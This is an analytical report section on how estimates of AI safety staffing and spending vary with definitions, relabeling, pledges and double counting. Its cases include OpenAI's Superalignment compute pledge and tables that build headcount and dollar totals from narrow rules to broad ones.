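Benchmark studies can't show whether companies overstate the staff or money they devote to safety. The best-documented gap between promise and delivery involves OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the processing capacity for training and running models.

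*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to that share and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, using the pledge to measure spending would overstate it by a factor of 10 to 20.

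One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. Suppose a company can use 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity doubles each year, to 800 units in the fourth. Over four years it uses 1,500 units. The same promise could mean very different amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Units for safety | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of first-year capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
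| 20% of first-year capacity, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 300 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, although many people probably understood the pledge that way. The vagueness doesn't excuse OpenAI, since the sources said the team got far less than 20% even of what the company had secured by July 2023. But a pledge is of little use in a spending estimate unless it specifies a base and a period.

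This case doesn't fit the definition of safety-washing very well, because few people doubted that the team was doing safety research. The problem was that much of the promised support never arrived.

Three years later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, which was OpenAI's riskiest. If that work used a tenth of all the company's compute, the monitoring would add only 2% to the total. Comparing only the two percentages could make it seem that OpenAI had finally kept its promise, but the earlier figure was for a research team's budget, and this one is the extra compute used to monitor particular systems.

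OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had had about 25 people, in May 2024 and reassigned the remaining staff. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. An estimator who searched for the team's name would have recorded a loss of about 25 people.

Other evidence suggests that part of the loss was real. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 were left. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. These are one critic's estimates, but they show that relabeling and departures can happen together. Telling the two apart would require a list of people and their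 current work.

There is much less evidence that other companies, or grant applicants, inflate their safety work. Ren and colleagues suggest three ways it could happen: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in the terms a funder prefers. All three are plausible, and the first could affect any headcount based on team names, such as McAleese's. But Ren and colleagues don't measure how often any of them occurs, and there seems to be no published audit comparing safety grant proposals with the work that followed. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how much of the field's growth comes from relabeling.

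### Labels that disappear

People also remove the "safety" label from existing work. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An estimator who counted only organizations with "safety" in their names would have dropped both.

For the British institute alone, this would remove the 75 full-time equivalents that McAleese assigned to it, or about 7% of the field's total. However, the institute changed its focus as well as its name. Its researchers on dangerous capabilities would still belong in most counts, but an estimator using a broad definition would need to check whether any work on bias had stopped.

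OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return, Fortune (2026) reported. The return for 2024, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026) explains that the wording has some legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. Critics took the change as a sign that safety had become a lower priority, and they may be right, but estimators can't tell from a mission statement whether anyone changed jobs.

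Job titles also seem to be splitting into specialties. Employers now advertise for specialists in evaluations, red-teaming, preparedness, misuse prevention and AI assurance, jobs that might once have been listed under "AI safety". The evidence for this trend comes mostly from the impressions of people who read job listings. If the trend is real, a count based on the words "AI safety" could shrink while the number of people doing the work grows.

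In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the first count had dropped the safety label by the second year but kept doing the same work. The second count of 1,300 would miss them, and adding them back gives 1,400. The first year's corrected total is still 1,200, so real growth is 17%, about twice the 8% we get by correcting only for people who newly adopted the label.

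### Correcting a count

The basic remedy is to write down a definition and apply it unchanged to every year. An estimator who discovers a reliability team that has always met the definition should add it to the earlier totals as well as the latest one. McAleese revised past headcounts upward partly for this reason.

Reapplying a definition is easiest for papers, because the old text is still available. Silva and Oduro, for example, used the same instructions for every year from 2020 through 2025. But this doesn't fully remove the effect of relabeling, because their language models classified papers from titles and abstracts written by the researchers who did the work. If those researchers began describing the same robustness experiments in the vocabulary of AI safety, more of their papers might be counted as safety work. An estimator could test for this by deleting words such as "safety"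 and "alignment" from a sample of abstracts and classifying them again. If many papers changed class, the count would depend heavily on vocabulary.

Past web pages about staff may be missing or vague, so it is better to ask people what they did before. Suppose the estimator in the example interviews a random 60 of the 300 newcomers and finds that 40 did the same work a year earlier. The best estimate is then 200 of the 300, with a 95% interval of about 170 to 230, so real growth was probably between 6% and 11%. Sixty interviews are enough to show that the measured 30% is far too high. The estimator should also interview some people who left the count, since otherwise the audit would find only relabeling that raised the total.

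A fixed definition eventually becomes outdated. One from 2016 might not mention attacks on AI agents. Statisticians who track consumer prices face a similar problem when people start buying new products, and they handle it by linking the old and new lists in a year when both are available. Suppose a count under an old definition rises from 1,000 in the first year to 1,100 in the second, and a broader definition gives 1,500 for the second year and 1,800 for the third. The linked growth is 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32, or 32% over two years. Comparing 1,800 directly with 1,000 would give 80%, mostly because of the new definition.

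None of these steps detects safety-washing, because work can meet a definition and still do little for safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. For individual projects, a before-and-after test on the same model would be more informative, if it measured both safety and capability.

Another proposal is to require researchers to explain in writing how their work would reduce existential risk from AI, which would give an auditor something to check. A commenter on Scholl's *Safetywashing* who had helped create X-Risk Sheets described them as a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce this risk. But a clever author can find a way that almost any AI project might help prevent a catastrophe, so the sheets could teach people to talk about safety without changing what they do. They would be most useful if someone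 other than the author later checked a random sample against the results.

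## How the choices multiply into totals orders of magnitude apart

Relabeling usually changes a count by tens of percent, while adding whole occupations changes it far more. Applying the disputed rules one after another raises the field's headcount from 600 to about 42,000 and its annual dollar total from about $570 million to $4.5 billion.

### Headcounts from the narrowest rule to the broadest

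The table starts with the technical staff in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and adds one group at a time. "Estimated" means someone worked the number out from public information or gave a round figure. "Guessed" means the number depends on at least one invented input.

| Staff added | Number | Range | Running total | Step ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated technical staff | 600 | | 600 | | Estimated |
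| Governance and support staff | 500 | 170–580 | 1,100 | 1.83 | Estimated |
| Adjacent academics, after weighting | 180 | 18–810 | 1,280 | 1.16 | Guessed |
| Responsible AI staff | 600 | 129–2,300 | 1,880 | 1.47 | Partly counted |
| Trust and safety staff at Meta | 40,000 | 5,900–40,000 | 41,880 | 22.3 | Estimated |

The only actual counts here are Microsoft's 400 or so responsible AI staff and the 5,900 EU moderators that Meta has to report. The other 200 responsible AI staff are the number Google planned to have. The low end of the responsible AI range, 129, includes only the full-time staff among the roughly 350 people in Microsoft's earlier count.

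Each step ratio is a running total divided by the one above it, so the ratios multiply to give the ratio of the top total to the bottom one:

1.83 × 1.16 × 1.47 × 22.3 ≈ 70

Trust and safety accounts for most of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps add up instead of multiplying, it contributes 73%, governance and support staff 14%, responsible AI 9% and academics 4%. Without trust and safety, the broadest total would be only about three times the narrowest. Using the low end of every range, the broadest total is 6,800, or 11 times the narrowest. Using the high end, it is 44,000, or 74 times the narrowest.

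A step ratio also depends on the order in which groups are added. If Meta's staff came directly after the technical staff, they would multiply the total by 68, and everyone else together would add only 3%. The number of people each group adds is the same in any order, so estimators should publish those numbers as well as the ratios.

Academics look unimportant only because of the weights applied to them. The 180 comes from multiplying about 90,000 academics working on AI by an assumed 1% relevant share, then applying Leech's 80% discount. Counting all 90,000 in full would raise the top total to about 132,000, or 220 times the bottom one, and make academics the largest step.

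### Spending from the narrowest rule to the broadest

No comparable set of totals exists for money, so the next table combines figures from funders and companies with some guesses.

| Spending added | Per year | Running total | Step ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants, 2025 | $566 million | $566 million | | Estimated |
| Government institutes | $40 million | $606 million | 1.07 | Guessed |
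| Company safety teams | $240 million | $846 million | 1.40 | Guessed |
| Responsible AI programs | $1,000 million | $1,846 million | 2.18 | Guessed |
| Meta's safety and security budget | $2,700 million | $4,546 million | 2.46 | Estimated |

The philanthropic figure is the sum of the 2025 column in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders that give mostly to reduce catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that total. The same funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

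Early totals were far smaller. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2018 figure of $9.09 million from Seb Farquhar, who left out adjacent work done for other reasons. Giving has clearly grown enormously since then, but dividing a later total by this one wouldn't give an exact growth rate, because the counting rules differ.

The table's government row multiplies the 135 FTEs that McAleese assigned to the British institute, the European AI Office and the American center by an assumed $300,000 each. This leaves out compute and any grants the institutes make. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. The fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding it to the government row could count some of the money twice.

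The company row is based on an assumed 240 people at $1 million each. That headcount is about midway between McAleese's 105 and the 373 attributed to Olson. The responsible AI row is based on a hypothetical 100 very large companies investing at the level that such companies in Stanford HAI's survey expected to. The last row is Meta's average for 2016 to 2021, since the company doesn't publish a yearly figure, and excludes other platforms.

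EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates global safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion but warns that such figures "depend heavily" on the definition. The table's total after adding company teams falls within that range.

The top spending total is eight times the bottom one, compared with 70 times for headcount, partly because moderation employs many people at a modest cost per person. Even if Meta had spent the whole $2.7 billion on its 40,000 people, it would have spent less than $70,000 on each. But the platform figure is very uncertain. If it were the $12 billion a year implied by a Meta official's higher claim, the top total would be 24 times the bottom one.

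The ratio is also changing quickly. If philanthropic giving rose to the level expected for 2026 and the other rows stayed the same, the top total would be only about three times the bottom one.

### Compute shared with product work

Pay is only part of what a company spends on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, about $60 million of every $1 billion spent on such compute would go to safety, more than the assumed cost of the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic.

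If the leading companies together used $10 billion of research compute a year and gave safety the same 6%, the company row would rise from $240 million to $840 million. The $10 billion is invented, but the example shows that leaving out compute could hide most of what companies spend on safety.

One advantage of compute over other measures is that it is relatively easy to verify. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development, as quoted in Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

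A share of compute does not measure a share of effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models. The 6% also covers only one week and depends on how Anthropic classified training that makes a model both more honest and more useful. A different rule for that training could give a very different share from the same records.

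### Grants, salaries and double counting

Nonprofits pay salaries out of grants, so adding their budgets to their funders' totals counts the same money twice. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), all of which are in Manifund's table. An estimator can avoid double counting by counting philanthropic money when donors give it and company money when companies spend it.

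Funders also give to one another. Manifund warns that some money may appear in more than one row, but expects little effect on the total. That seems right for 2026, because removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and Manifund itself, which largely pass on other donors' money, would lower the $1.85 billion total by about 3%.

Many funders support several causes, so only part of their giving should count toward AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the organizations that SFF recommended by what their websites described, and assigned 86% of $34 million, or about $29 million, to AI. Manifund's table lists $35 million for SFF. For 2026, the table includes $100 million for the Swiss funder Macroscopic, although that is the most Macroscopic plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

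Even one funder's giving in a single year can be totaled in several ways. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's public database lists $324 million in its AI fund, or $409 million with a second fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building. This figure can be larger than the AI fund's $324 million, despite its narrower description, because the database omits some grants.

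Comparing money with staff can reveal problems in either figure. McAleese's tables list about 850 FTEs outside AI companies and government institutes. Dividing the $566 million among them gives roughly $670,000 each, while SFF's partner organization recently advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000. Compute and overheads could explain some of the difference. The grants probably also support many people McAleese missed, and some of the money is for later years.

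### Pledges that cover several years

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Such commitments can cover several years of spending. For example, it recently granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. Counting both grants in full when they are committed adds more than $138 million to one year's total, while spreading them evenly over their terms adds about $58 million to each of the first two years.

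Manifund's 2026 column mixes the two methods. It includes Coefficient Giving's commitments in full, but only about $10 million from the GTR AI Safety Fund, whose founder pledged €50 million over three to seven years. It leaves out NVIDIA's pledge of compute "valued at $250 million" over five years. Adding the full pledge would raise the total by 13%, and adding a fifth of it, by less than 3%.

Money can also remain unspent long after it is announced. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report that Manifund cites. Manifund expects $250 million of the foundation's 2026 giving to go to AI safety, but it extrapolated that figure from $130 million in grants the foundation was finalizing in June.

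Philanthropic assets are an even less direct measure of spending. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in such assets. At a 10% yearly payout, that would be $37 billion a year, or 20 times the expected 2026 total for AI safety. But nobody has committed all of that money to AI safety, and its value depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic shares are worth.

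### How much of a gap comes from the definition

Widening the definition while keeping the same set of conference papers multiplied the count by about five. Most of the 26-fold gap between ETO's count and Silva and Oduro's, however, came from the sampling frame.

Spending estimates rarely allow such a clean test, but an estimator can change one thing at a time. This table goes from one funder's 2025 grants to the broadest total for 2026:

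| Change | New total | Ratio | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants | $409 million | | |
| Add the other philanthropic funders | $566 million | 1.38 | Sampling frame |
| Add government institutes and company safety teams | $846 million | 1.49 | Sampling frame |
| Use expected 2026 figures for philanthropy | $2,132 million | 2.52 | Date |
| Add responsible AI and Meta's budget | $5,832 million | 2.74 | Definition |

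Adding government institutes and company teams counts as a change to the sampling frame because much of their work would meet even a narrow definition of AI safety. They were missing because the starting list covered only one philanthropic funder. Most responsible AI and platform safety work would not meet a narrow definition, so including it means broadening the definition.

The final total is 14 times the first. In this order, changing the frame multiplies the total by about 2.1, the date by 2.5 and the definition by 2.7. But applying the broader definition first, to the original $409 million, would multiply it by 10. The definition's factor is therefore between 2.7 and 10, depending on the order, and anyone who reports a single factor for it should give the order too.

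The projection method can matter as much as the date. In July, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected 2026 giving by Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, from the growth in its reported lifetime giving. That total had risen from $89 million to $266 million in half a year, and doubling the increase gives $354 million for 2026. The November edition instead used Longview's own target of $200 million. The $154 million drop in the estimate doesn't show that Longview gave less.

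Units affect headcounts more. Microsoft's 400 people would be about 220 FTEs if half of them worked on responsible AI full-time and the rest spent a tenth of their time on it. Most of the jump from 1,880 to 41,880 in the headcount table comes from the change in definition, but some comes from switching from FTEs to a figure that includes contractors and perhaps part-time staff.

### Recomputing a published comparison

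The 3.4% that Mentat attributes to Olson divides about 373 people who work directly on safety by more than 11,000 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Many of those other employees also support the safety teams. The figure is a fair measure of safety's share of the workforce, but it poorly reflects how companies divide their researchers between safety and capabilities.

A better comparison would be safety researchers as a share of all researchers. Suppose a quarter of the 11,000 employees, or 2,750 people, develop or study models, though the true fraction probably varies a lot between companies. If all 373 safety staff are among them, safety's share is 14%. That is about six other researchers for each one in safety, compared with 28 other employees for each safety worker in the original figures.

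However, some of the 373 may work in policy or trust and safety. Using only the 85 technical safety researchers that McAleese counted at three of the companies gives 3.1%, or one for every 31 other researchers. Correcting the denominator roughly quadruples the percentage, and narrowing the numerator brings it back to about where it started. The 3.4% could therefore be close to right for researchers, but only because the two mismatches cancel out.

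### What an estimate has to state

Readers can compare two estimates only if they can see which choices differ. The last column shows how to state those choices for the $566 million in philanthropic grants.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | People, FTEs, papers or dollars. For dollars, whether donors have pledged, committed or paid them | US dollars, mostly committed |
| Sampling frame | The list used, and known gaps in it | 13 philanthropic funders. Leaves out governments, companies and some smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants |
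| Date | The period covered and when the estimator compiled the figures | Calendar year 2025, as listed on November 1, 2026 |
| Inclusion rule | The written test for each item | Grants from AI safety programs, as identified by the funders or by Manifund |
| Borderline classes | Whether each is in, out or in a separate subtotal | Policy and field-building in. Company responsible AI programs and platform safety out. Some general work on catastrophic risk probably in |
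| Weights | The share of each item that counts, and its relevance weight | All set to 1, even for SFF, which gave an estimated 86% of its money to AI |
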